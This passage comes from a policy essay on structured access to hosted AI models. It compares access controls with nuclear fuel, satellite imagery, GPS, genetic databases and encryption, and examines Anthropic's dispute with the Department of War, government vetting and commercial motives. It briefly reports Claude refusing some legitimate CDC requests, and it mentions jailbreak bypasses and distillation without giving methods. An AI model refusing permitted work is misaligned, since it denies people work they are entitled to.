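The United Arab Emirates accepted such an arrangement. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and plutonium extraction, and it now runs four large reactors on imported fuel. Iran did not give up enrichment, although Russia supplies fuel for its Bushehr power station and agreed to take it back after use. Iran built its own enrichment plants, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. A fuel service satisfies a government that wants electricity, but not one that wants the option of a weapon or doesn't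 trust foreign suppliers.

The IAEA has tried to address the second problem with a fuel bank. Since 2019 it has kept about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. Businesses that depend on a hosted model have no comparable reserve. The closest equivalent is an open-weight model, but releasing a model's weights ends the developer's control over how people use it.

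Secrecy about enrichment failed at least once. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. He later led a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the buyers needed thousands of precisely made parts as well as the designs. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying some of these parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that year.

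The analogy with AI fails most seriously here. Someone who steals a model's weights needs no rare parts except computer chips, which they can rent, and could run the model the same day. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check that none is missing, but no similar check would reveal a stolen model, because copying the file leaves the original in place.

### Satellite images and the GPS signal

A 1992 law allowed American companies to sell pictures from their own satellites if they had a government licence. The companies kept the satellites, and the government limited how much detail they could sell. Until 2014, the sharpest images they could sell to the public had a resolution of 50 centimetres. Each pixel covered a square of ground that wide, so a family car was about nine pixels long and four wide. In 2014, the government allowed 25 centimetres.

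Congress set a special limit for Israel in 1996, barring US companies from selling satellite images of the country that were sharper than those commercially available from foreign companies. Regulators set the limit at 2 metres and kept it there for years after a French satellite operator began selling images at about 50 centimetres. In 2020 they changed it to 40 centimetres.

New licensing rules that year applied the same idea to the whole industry. The regulator now imposes very few conditions if customers could get substantially the same images from a source outside its control. The rules apply premise 5, because the strictness of the control depends on what substitutes exist.

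The government can also order companies to stop taking or selling images of an area. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, it instead bought exclusive rights to the images from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. This kept the images from other customers without a legal fight, but buying exclusive rights would have been far more expensive with a dozen competing satellites.

The limits on satellite images lasted as long as they did because satellites are expensive and few companies could launch one. They weakened because American law did not bind foreign companies. AI developers also face a problem that satellite operators did not, because someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can use them to train a similar model.

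GPS is a simpler case, because the US military owned every satellite and did not vet civilian users. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it deliberately made the public signal less accurate, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. It kept a precise, encrypted signal for its own forces and allies.

Engineers soon found that a receiver at a known location could calculate the error and broadcast a correction. If the signal places a lighthouse 60 metres too far east, a nearby ship can shift its own calculated position 60 metres west. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting such corrections to ships, removing an error that another part of the government had added. The military had itself switched the error off during the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, because many of its troops were using civilian receivers.

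President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, and civilian GPS accuracy improved overnight to within about 20 metres. By then the military could deny the signal in a particular region, so it could interfere with an enemy without making navigation less safe for civilians elsewhere.

This lesson only partly applies to AI. The GPS error was easy to remove because it was nearly the same for every receiver in an area, whereas the difference between a weak model and a strong one is not a fixed error that users can subtract. But GPS does show a drawback of weakening a service for everyone, since the people with the most to gain from full accuracy were also the most likely to get it back.

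### Genetic databases

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health. UK Biobank holds similar information on about 500,000 British volunteers. Neither publishes individual records. Researchers apply with a description of their project, and their institution shares responsibility for protecting the data. Committees of NIH staff decide who may use dbGaP, and UK Biobank reviews its own applications.

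At first the NIH let anyone see average results from the studies in dbGaP. In 2008 researchers showed that someone who already had a person's DNA could use these averages to work out whether that person had taken part in a study. Suppose 30% of the public carries a genetic variant, compared with 31% of a study's participants. A person who carries it is very slightly more likely to be a participant. Tens of thousands of these small differences together can be convincing evidence. If the study was about schizophrenia, knowing that someone took part could reveal their diagnosis. The NIH put the averages behind its access controls that year, then reopened most of them in 2018 after judging that the benefits outweighed the risk.

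Distillation and extraction exploit hosted models in a similar way, by combining many answers that each reveal little.

The known breaches mostly involve approved users. In 2009 a Yale team retracted a paper because it reported results from dbGaP data before an agreed date. Researchers approved to use UK Biobank have posted participants' data on the code-sharing site GitHub along with their software. In April 2026 the British government told Parliament that sellers had advertised UK Biobank data on an Alibaba marketplace, and traced the data to institutions with approved access.

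Downloads made these breaches harder to prevent. Approved researchers traditionally received a copy of the data, which neither organisation could retrieve after a project ended. UK Biobank has since moved researchers to a cloud platform, where they analyse the data without downloading most of it. Shevlane recommends the same change for AI, for much the same reason.

A medical database can often hide volunteers' identities without hindering honest users, because a scientist studying heart disease only needs patterns among thousands of people. But honest users of an AI model may need the dangerous capability itself, as when a security tester needs the same ability to write exploits that a criminal does.

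### Encryption, a control on copyable software

In the 1990s the US government tried to control strong encryption software, which people could copy for free, by treating it as a weapon and requiring a licence to export it. Companies could generally sell foreigners only a weakened version, often with a 40-bit key. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to try enough of them to read a protected message.

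Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters exported a later version on paper and scanned it back into a computer in Europe. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government removed most of the restrictions in 2000.

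The controls also did lasting harm to honest users. Many websites kept supporting the weak versions long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force some browsers to use them.

Once a model's weights are published, a government would find them as hard to restrict as encryption software. A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to control. Few companies can afford to develop a leading AI model, whereas the mathematics of strong encryption was already public and one programmer could turn it into a product.

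### The conditions for success

Five conditions help explain these results: a scarce physical input, few suppliers, inspection, no easy substitute, and rules that all the main suppliers share.

| | Scarce physical input | Few suppliers | Inspection | No easy substitute | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| DNA synthesis | Partly | About 200 | Beginning in the US | Mostly | Partly |
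| Satellite images | Yes | At first | Through US licences | At first | No |
| GPS | Yes | Yes | Not of users | No | No |
| Genetic databases | No | Yes | Limited after download | Partly | Partly |
| Encryption | No | No | Little | No | No |
| Hosted AI | Partly | At the frontier | Limited | For some months | No |

Six precedents are too few to measure how much each condition matters. Nuclear fuel met nearly all of the conditions and encryption met none, so comparing those two doesn't show which conditions mattered. The cases in between are more useful. Satellite companies had a scarce physical input, but the US limits loosened because foreign companies were not bound by them. The US military was the only supplier of GPS, but users could correct the signal. UK Biobank vetted its users but still lost control of data they could copy.

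Hosted AI meets the second condition best, because only a few companies can train a leading model. It partly meets the first, since advanced chips are scarce and expensive. But once someone has the weights of a finished model, they need far less computing power to run it than its developer needed to train it.

Inspection is much weaker for AI than for nuclear fuel. A developer can monitor its own customers, but no body like the IAEA inspects the developers, and government testers depend largely on the companies' cooperation. Some dangerous abilities become available in open-weight models within months. The leading developers also have no common rules on which abilities to restrict, so a user whom one company refuses can try another.

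Hosted AI therefore looks more like commercial satellite imagery in its early years than like nuclear fuel. Its controls can work while few companies have the capability, but they will probably loosen as others catch up. Governments can't easily make chips scarcer or stop researchers abroad from improving their models. They could do more to establish inspections and shared rules, as the United States is now trying to do for synthetic DNA after two decades of relying on voluntary compliance.

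## Who should decide about access

The company that hosts a model usually decides who may use it, for what and for how long. Shevlane acknowledges an obvious criticism of structured access, which is that it concentrates power in the hands of developers. They may decide badly, especially if they profit from selling access, and it may be impossible to hold them to account. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights would not spread power as widely as critics suppose.

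### Whether open weights spread power

The first reason relies on a distinction between freedoms and powers drawn by Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar of the early twentieth century. A person has a freedom to do something if they have no duty to refrain from it. They have a power if they can change what other people are allowed to do. Suppose everyone in a town downloads an image generator. Each resident is free to make pictures with it, but none of them can stop a neighbour from making a humiliating fake of them. "Democratising" AI can mean letting many people use it, or letting people decide together how others may use it. Open release gives many people use of a model but can undermine collective decisions about it, because the town can't change the copies people have downloaded.

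This is a good argument against open release, but it only weakly supports leaving decisions to developers, because the residents have no say over a hosted image generator either unless its developer gives them one. Shevlane concludes that only a wider system of governance can share out the power that structured access gives to developers.

Critics of structured access can draw on another of Hohfeld's terms, immunity, which a person has when someone else lacks the power to change their legal position. People who hold a copy of a model have something similar in practice, because its developer can't withdraw it or add new restrictions. These critics value open weights as protection from a single gatekeeper. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, for example, see it as a benefit that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave. The order of 12 June, which cut off Fable 5's users,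 supports the critics' argument.

Having a copy of a model protects people from losing access to it, whether they are legitimate users or fraudsters. It doesn't guarantee access to the next model, and the few companies that publish strong models could stop at any time. People without powerful hardware still need someone to host the model, though they can choose between several hosts.

Shevlane's second reason is that wide availability doesn't necessarily help the weak. When handcuffs are easy to buy, the police benefit most, because the law allows them to arrest people. Similarly, an employer can use AI to watch its staff, who can't demand to use it on the boss.

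How much a person gains from access to a model depends on what else they need to benefit from it. Workplace surveillance requires authority over the workers and data about them, but legal drafting requires neither, so a tenant facing eviction may gain more from a free model than a landlord who already has a solicitor.

Restricting access to a model may not help those with less power. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, while a small hospital would have struggled to qualify. But Shevlane points out that a developer can also refuse powerful users, such as a government that wants to use AI for political repression. In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the US government could do with Claude.

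### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, over how the department could use Claude. Anthropic already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations when the department asked, in autumn 2025, for a contract that permitted all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

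Both sides had serious arguments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a veto over the department. In support of his position, voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date, and the department would often be the first to judge what the law allowed.

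On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a national security danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March.

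Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

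The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also can't see how the department uses Claude. Its two restrictions were therefore contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce.

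On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the relevant definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that the department will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour in training. It also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

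Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic's lawyer had told the court that the department could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

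Both rulings remain in force because the two laws define the risk differently. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

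So far, the dispute is poor evidence that a developer can restrain a government. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the customer, and Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal achieves little if another will supply an equal model, whether the customer is a hacker or an army. The majority's reasoning might also apply to other use controls. If shaping a model to decline some tasks is enough to create a supply-chain risk, any developer that sells to the government could be vulnerable.

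### Government approval of customers

The US government has also begun to decide who else may use the strongest models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order for a framework that would let officials spend up to 30 days vetting advanced models for national security risks before release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary.

On 26 June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The administration had approved all of them. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the customers. OpenAI said that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

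By July the government's role extended beyond single releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. The White House's description is hard to believe so soon after the order of 12 June, because a developer that had watched Anthropic comply would have good reason to treat a request as compulsory.

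Companies on the government's "trusted partner" list can use the most advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that people outside the administration are confused about the programme. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) adds that many details of the process were confidential. A company left off the list can't show that officials misapplied their criteria if it doesn't know what the criteria are.

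The framework would also exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption preserves the protection that critics of a single gatekeeper want, and open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. But the government would then vet only models that their developers can later withdraw, even though nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

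### The European Union's written rules

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code lists staged access as one possible safety measure. A developer might limit its API to vetted users, admit more people as it learns from monitoring, and withhold the weights at first. Under the code, developers should publish their criteria for choosing outside evaluators, but there is no similar rule for choosing customers.

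The Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. The Commission must state its exact grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In June the US administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes, although it presumably considered the case urgent. The European rules give a hospital that would lose the model no equivalent right to a hearing.

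### Company, state or independent body

Shevlane suggests that independent civil society bodies, rather than governments, could set the standards for access. The shared hub that Shevlane proposed for hosting models could itself decide who gets access. No such organisation controls access to the leading models, so the table's last column is a forecast.

| | Developer | State | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
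| Expertise | Knows the model best | Has intelligence about attackers | Would have to hire experts and get information from both |
| Accountability | Mainly to owners and customers | To voters, legislators and courts, if it acts openly | To whoever appoints its members |
| Conflicts of interest | Sells access and competes with some applicants | Uses the models itself and has political opponents | Depends on who pays for it |
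| Risk of abuse | Favouring partners or its own products | Punishing critics or exempting itself | Serving the developers or officials it should restrain |

Developers have the best technical knowledge, as the memo about Claude shows. The department misunderstood how its supplier's model worked, and Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked. But a developer may know much less about its applicants. An intelligence agency is more likely to know, for example, that a small consultancy is a front for a foreign military.

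Companies also correct their mistakes unevenly. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. An individual researcher with the same complaint would probably have had to use a support form.

States have the strongest claim to make rules for everyone, but secrecy weakens that claim because voters and legislators can't judge a list they haven't seen. Courts can help when officials leave a record. Lin could test the department's reasons because the government had to file them in court. But Anthropic waited almost six months for her ruling, and most companies could not afford such a case.

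An independent body would avoid some of these conflicts and create others. If developers funded it, it might hesitate to overrule them. Credit rating agencies, which earn fees from the issuers whose debt they rate, gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. If the government funded the body, officials could threaten to cut its budget. A body that hosted many developers' models would also be an attractive target for thieves, and a government could cut off access to all the models with one order.

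The body could avoid the last two problems by hearing appeals and leaving the models with their developers. Suppose 10,000 people and organisations apply to developers each year, developers reject 20% of them, and a quarter of the rejected applicants appeal. The body would hear 500 cases a year, which a small staff could manage. Developers would have to agree in advance to follow its decisions, or a law would have to require them to.

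One option is to divide decisions about access among several institutions. Legislators would set the limits that apply to everyone, including government agencies. Developers would make the first decision on each applicant, and the state would warn them about particular threats. An independent body would hear appeals against developers, and courts would review government orders. This is slower than leaving every decision to one company, but it would prevent any single institution from both writing the rules and making the final decision on a refusal.

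### What a fair procedure would need

Applicants need published criteria to know whether to apply and what evidence to provide. The criteria should be specific enough to check, such as a named security standard and proof of permission to test a system, rather than a vague phrase like "trustworthy organisations". A developer can publish such criteria without revealing how its classifiers detect misuse.

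A developer should give reasons when it refuses access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that, unless there is real urgency, the government must notify a domestic company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing before labeling it a security risk. Constitutional law does not impose this duty on private developers, but they could adopt a simpler version. For example, a developer could tell a researcher that the identity check failed or that it could not confirm the researcher's employer. Some reasons, such as the exact pattern that triggered a ban, would help an attacker, so the developer could show those only to the body that hears appeals.

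An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision, and it has to be quick. The Department of War sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March and rejected the company's request for reconsideration on 3 June, 76 days later. A defender who waited that long would lose about 60% of a four-month head start over attackers. In an emergency, a developer or a government could suspend access first and hold a hearing within a few days.

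Equal treatment means applying the same criteria to similar applicants, whatever their size, nationality or politics, unless a published rule makes one of these relevant. Reviewers could test this by removing names from a sample of old applications and deciding them again. If a large bank and a small charity had submitted much the same evidence but only the bank was given access, the developer would have to explain why. Exemptions for government agencies should be public too.

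Outside auditors should examine approvals as well as refusals, because someone who got access by mistake will never appeal. If 2% of approvals were mistakes, a random sample of 200 would contain about four of them on average, and the chance of it containing none would be under 2%. Auditors would need to see confidential files, but they could publish the number of applications, the share refused, the typical wait and how often appeals succeeded. The government should publish the same figures for its own list.

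## Safety practice or commercial advantage

A developer that controls who may use its model usually also sells that access, so nearly every restriction could have a commercial motive. People arguing about this often conflate three questions: why the developer restricts access, whether the restriction reduces harm, and whether it weakens competition. Each question depends on different facts, so answering one does not answer the others.

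Suppose a developer offers its best hacking model only to ten large companies, which excludes both criminals and a small security firm. If neither the criminals nor the firm can get an equal model elsewhere, the restriction reduces harm and weakens competition. If a second developer has vetted the firm and sells it an equal model, the restriction only reduces harm. If an equal Chinese model is free to download but the firm's customers won't accept Chinese software, the restriction only weakens competition, because the criminals can use the download and the firm can't. If both can use it, the restriction has neither effect. In each case, the developer might have acted from fear of hackers or from a wish to charge more.

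### How restrictions can protect profits

OpenAI admitted a commercial motive when it began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It said sales would help pay for its research and described commercial products as one way to have "enough funding to succeed". That September it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. OpenAI (2020) reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications for the API by then. A WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* noted that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release the year before it began selling businesses a more powerful model.

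The contracts show commercial interest more plainly. OpenAI bars business customers from using its models' outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products. A clause in Anthropic's commercial terms, recorded by ConductAtlas, bars customers from using its services to build any competing product. Such terms are common. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared 30 developers and found that 16 banned building a competing service, six specifically banned training other models on their outputs, and eight had no explicit ban of this kind.

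Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, distinguish terms against competition from terms against misuse, such as spreading disinformation. They consider the terms against competition bad for the public and doubt that courts would enforce them. Developers probably have no copyright in their models' output, and competition law may invalidate a contract that keeps rivals out. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms.

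A developer that hosts its model can avoid that weakness, because it can block a request without a judge ruling on whether the contract is valid. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 through limits, which it initially hid, on building leading AI models. They covered work such as designing AI chips and the systems that train large models. The system card (the safety document published with the model), quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, said that the terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models and that the safeguards would enforce this ban. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but those would include its most direct competitors.

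Anthropic also gave the safety reason that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without "commensurate safeguards". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, after the backlash, a spokesperson added that the limits would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. The concern about foreign adversaries supports a narrower rule than the one Anthropic described, which depended on the subject of the request, not the customer's country.

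Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's rule. He argued that if the aim is to stop AI from speeding up its own development, the company with the best model should stop using it for that work and let everyone else use it. Either rule could slow some dangerous work, but Howard's would slow the leader and help developers with weak safeguards catch up. Anthropic's would restrain those developers while Anthropic continued its own research, which would protect its lead.

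### The charges against the Mythos restriction

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, some critics called it a sales technique. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling chosen customers a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He accepted that some safety concerns were real. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic gave Glasswing's members up to $100 million in free use. OpenAI is also Anthropic's main competitor and restricts its own hacking models in much the same way.

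Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made two different accusations. In April he dismissed the alarm about Mythos as "BS from self-delusion" (Ziyauddin, 2026), which would make Anthropic mistaken but sincere. The previous November, after Anthropic described an espionage campaign that used Claude, he had accused companies like it of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. David Sacks made the same charge, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

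Events in 2026 only partly support the charge of regulatory capture. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed its unpublished testing framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that have seen the rules have an advantage because they can prepare for them. But the framework would reportedly exempt open-weight models, the opposite of what LeCun feared. One company also lost its two newest models for more than two weeks in June, which probably would not have happened if it had strong influence over its regulators.

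A third group of critics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted Mythos. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic said safety was its only motive, but that the suspicion grew as the company's services became unreliable.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson develops this explanation in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. A chip serving one customer can't serve another at the same time, so a company short of chips does best to serve those who will pay most. Flat-rate subscribers would have made the shortage worse, because they pay the same however much they use. Thompson adds that limiting access makes distillation harder, which protects prices from cheap open-weight competitors. He still supported using Mythos to fix software before attackers could exploit it.

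A shortage of chips explains some of Anthropic's decisions better than others. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge for use after that until it had enough capacity. Anyone could still buy access through the API. If a chip shortage had been the only problem in April, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview the same way, at a high price and without vetting buyers.

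### What the developers can say in reply

A company that exaggerates a danger to increase sales would not normally refuse those sales. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for two months, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping their strongest models for internal use. Withholding a model is good evidence that a company sincerely believes in the danger if it gives up a lot of money by doing so.

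How much revenue a company gives up by withholding a new model depends on whether it has spare chips. Suppose the new model needs twice as much computing power per answer as the old one and sells for twice the price. If every chip is busy, the company earns the same from either model, so it loses nothing in the short run by withholding the new one. If customers would pay four times the price, each chip running the old model earns only half what it could. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, but Anthropic has not published how much computing power each one needs.

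Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, offers better evidence about motive. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in technology. People with nothing to sell share the concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Some employees have also left AI companies to warn about the products made there, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares.

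Alexander's evidence makes a deliberate plot unlikely. It does not show that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell in April, since people can sincerely fear superintelligence and still misjudge a particular model. Nor does it change the effect on competition. Thompson also thinks Anthropic believes what it says, but finds this more worrying than cynicism, because people who are sure of their good intentions may find a safety reason for whatever suits their business.

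Free or subsidised access is another reply to the charge that restrictions serve commercial interests. Anthropic gave credits to Glasswing's members, and OpenAI subsidises access for essential services. Some recipients could never have paid, but others may become customers when the subsidy runs out, much as software companies give students free copies and later sell to their employers.

OpenAI can also point to gpt-oss, the two models whose weights it published in August 2025, as evidence that it does not oppose openness as such. It also had a business reason to publish them. Before the release, Fortune (2025) quoted Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, as saying that an open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want ChatGPT or its API.

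The safeguards can be real even if they also bring a commercial advantage. A swimming pool that bans glass bottles may sell more drinks at its own café, but the ban still prevents cut feet. The café's profit is a reason to check whether the ban goes further than safety requires, for instance by covering plastic bottles too.

### Five tests

Outsiders have to infer a company's motives from its behavior. They can ask whether a restriction is based on measured danger, whether the developer lifts it when the danger passes, whether competitors can qualify for access, whether the developer publishes its reasons and evidence, and whether it would let someone else decide. The table applies these tests to three of the restrictions.

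| Test | Hacking controls on Fable and Mythos | Limits on building leading AI models | Contract bans on building competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows measured danger | Mostly | Unclear | No |
| Lifted when danger passes | Partly | Too early to tell | No sign of it |
| Open to competitors | To some | No route announced at launch | Only by exception |
| Reasons and evidence public | Largely | Reasons, but little evidence | Very little |
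| Outside decider accepted | Partly, under pressure | No sign of it | Courts could decide, but rarely have the chance |

The hacking controls match the danger most closely. In independent measurements, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws but much less clearly ahead at finding them, and in September Anthropic relaxed the rule on finding them. For the limits on building AI models, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card that it was uncertain how severe the risk was. The contract bans apply regardless of danger. They cover weak models as well as strong ones, and even Anthropic's terms for schools include one.

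Nine weeks after giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a public model of the same class. It says its safeguards had become good enough. In its own tests they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although the testers in that case did not try to evade them. A cynic could reply that Anthropic had overstated the danger. Reece (2026) quotes the company arguing in June that other models, including GPT-5.5, could match the ability shown in the government's jailbreak report. But that argument concerned one narrow bypass, so it does not contradict what Anthropic had said in April about Mythos as a whole.

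Developers do worse on this test with the weights themselves. OpenAI removed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, when people could already download far stronger models. Publishing the old weights could have added very little danger. OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep them private, such as protecting details of its designs, but these are mostly commercial.

Some of Anthropic's competitors could use Mythos Preview, including Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI models, and Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products that overlap with Anthropic's code scanner. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, so its access is weaker evidence that Anthropic treats competitors fairly. Anthropic said its limits on building AI models were meant to address developers without good safeguards, which suggests an exception for developers that have them. The launch announcement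 described special access for security experts and biologists, but none for AI developers. OpenAI's services agreement, by contrast, allows some exceptions to its ban on training competing models.

Technology writer Om Malik complained in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026) that Anthropic wants people to accept its story instead of checking it. This is too harsh about the hacking controls, because Anthropic published test results and a ledger of the flaws its models had found, which critics used against it. The complaint fits the limits on building AI models much better, because users learned of them from a 319-page system card, while Anthropic's launch announcement explained the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation at length.

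Whether a company would accept an outside decider is the hardest test to apply. Anthropic obeyed the order of 12 June within hours while disputing the reasons for it, and later agreed to give government testers early access. It also went to court against the Department of War. These disputes are weak evidence of its general attitude to outside decisions, because a company can have good reasons to distrust one minister and still accept a fair tribunal. An offer to follow the decisions of an independent appeals body would be stronger evidence that it accepts them. Anthropic is also drafting a shared standard for judging jailbreaks, which would limit its own discretion but let large companies write the rules.

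Predictions can supplement the tests. In June, Thompson suspected that Anthropic would eventually train its models on the customer logs it had begun keeping for safety. Anthropic had promised not to, and in September it offered to let customers hold the logs themselves, which makes such training harder. Thompson also expected Anthropic, in the name of safety, to sell more of its models' abilities inside finished products and to restrict the API. Anthropic's code scanner, which uses Mythos 5 but returns only limited results, partly fits that prediction.

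The five tests are more useful for choosing what to regulate than for judging a company's sincerity, since a cynical company could pass them all and a sincere one could fail some. Regulators could leave the hacking controls largely to developers and require a way for AI developers with good safeguards to qualify for access. Henderson and Lemley would go further and have legislators, not companies, decide which uses of AI are unlawful. That would separate rules against fraud from rules against competing with the developer, which a developer can now put in the same contract.

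### What open-weight developers gain

Developers that publish their weights have commercial reasons too. Thompson argued in April that Meta should publish its new Muse model because a free model would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI most. Meta earns its money from advertising and has no cloud business to protect, so it could push down its competitors' prices at little cost to itself. Moonshot gives away its models' weights but sells subscriptions to people without the hardware to run them. LeCun, who in June compared the US restrictions on Fable and Mythos to banning the printing press, has founded an open-source AI company that raised €1 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

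David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that openness does little by itself to spread power, because a few large companies control the computing power, data and software tools that AI depends on. A company that publishes a model can also benefit from the unpaid work of outsiders who improve it. On this view, hosting a model and publishing its weights can both strengthen companies that are already large.

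Even open weights can come with terms against competition. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade people to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Llama 3.1's licence dropped that ban and instead required developers to begin the name of any derived model with "Llama", which advertised Meta's product. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium forbade people to use the model's images to build another foundational model. These companies must rely on the courts to enforce such terms on downloaded copies.
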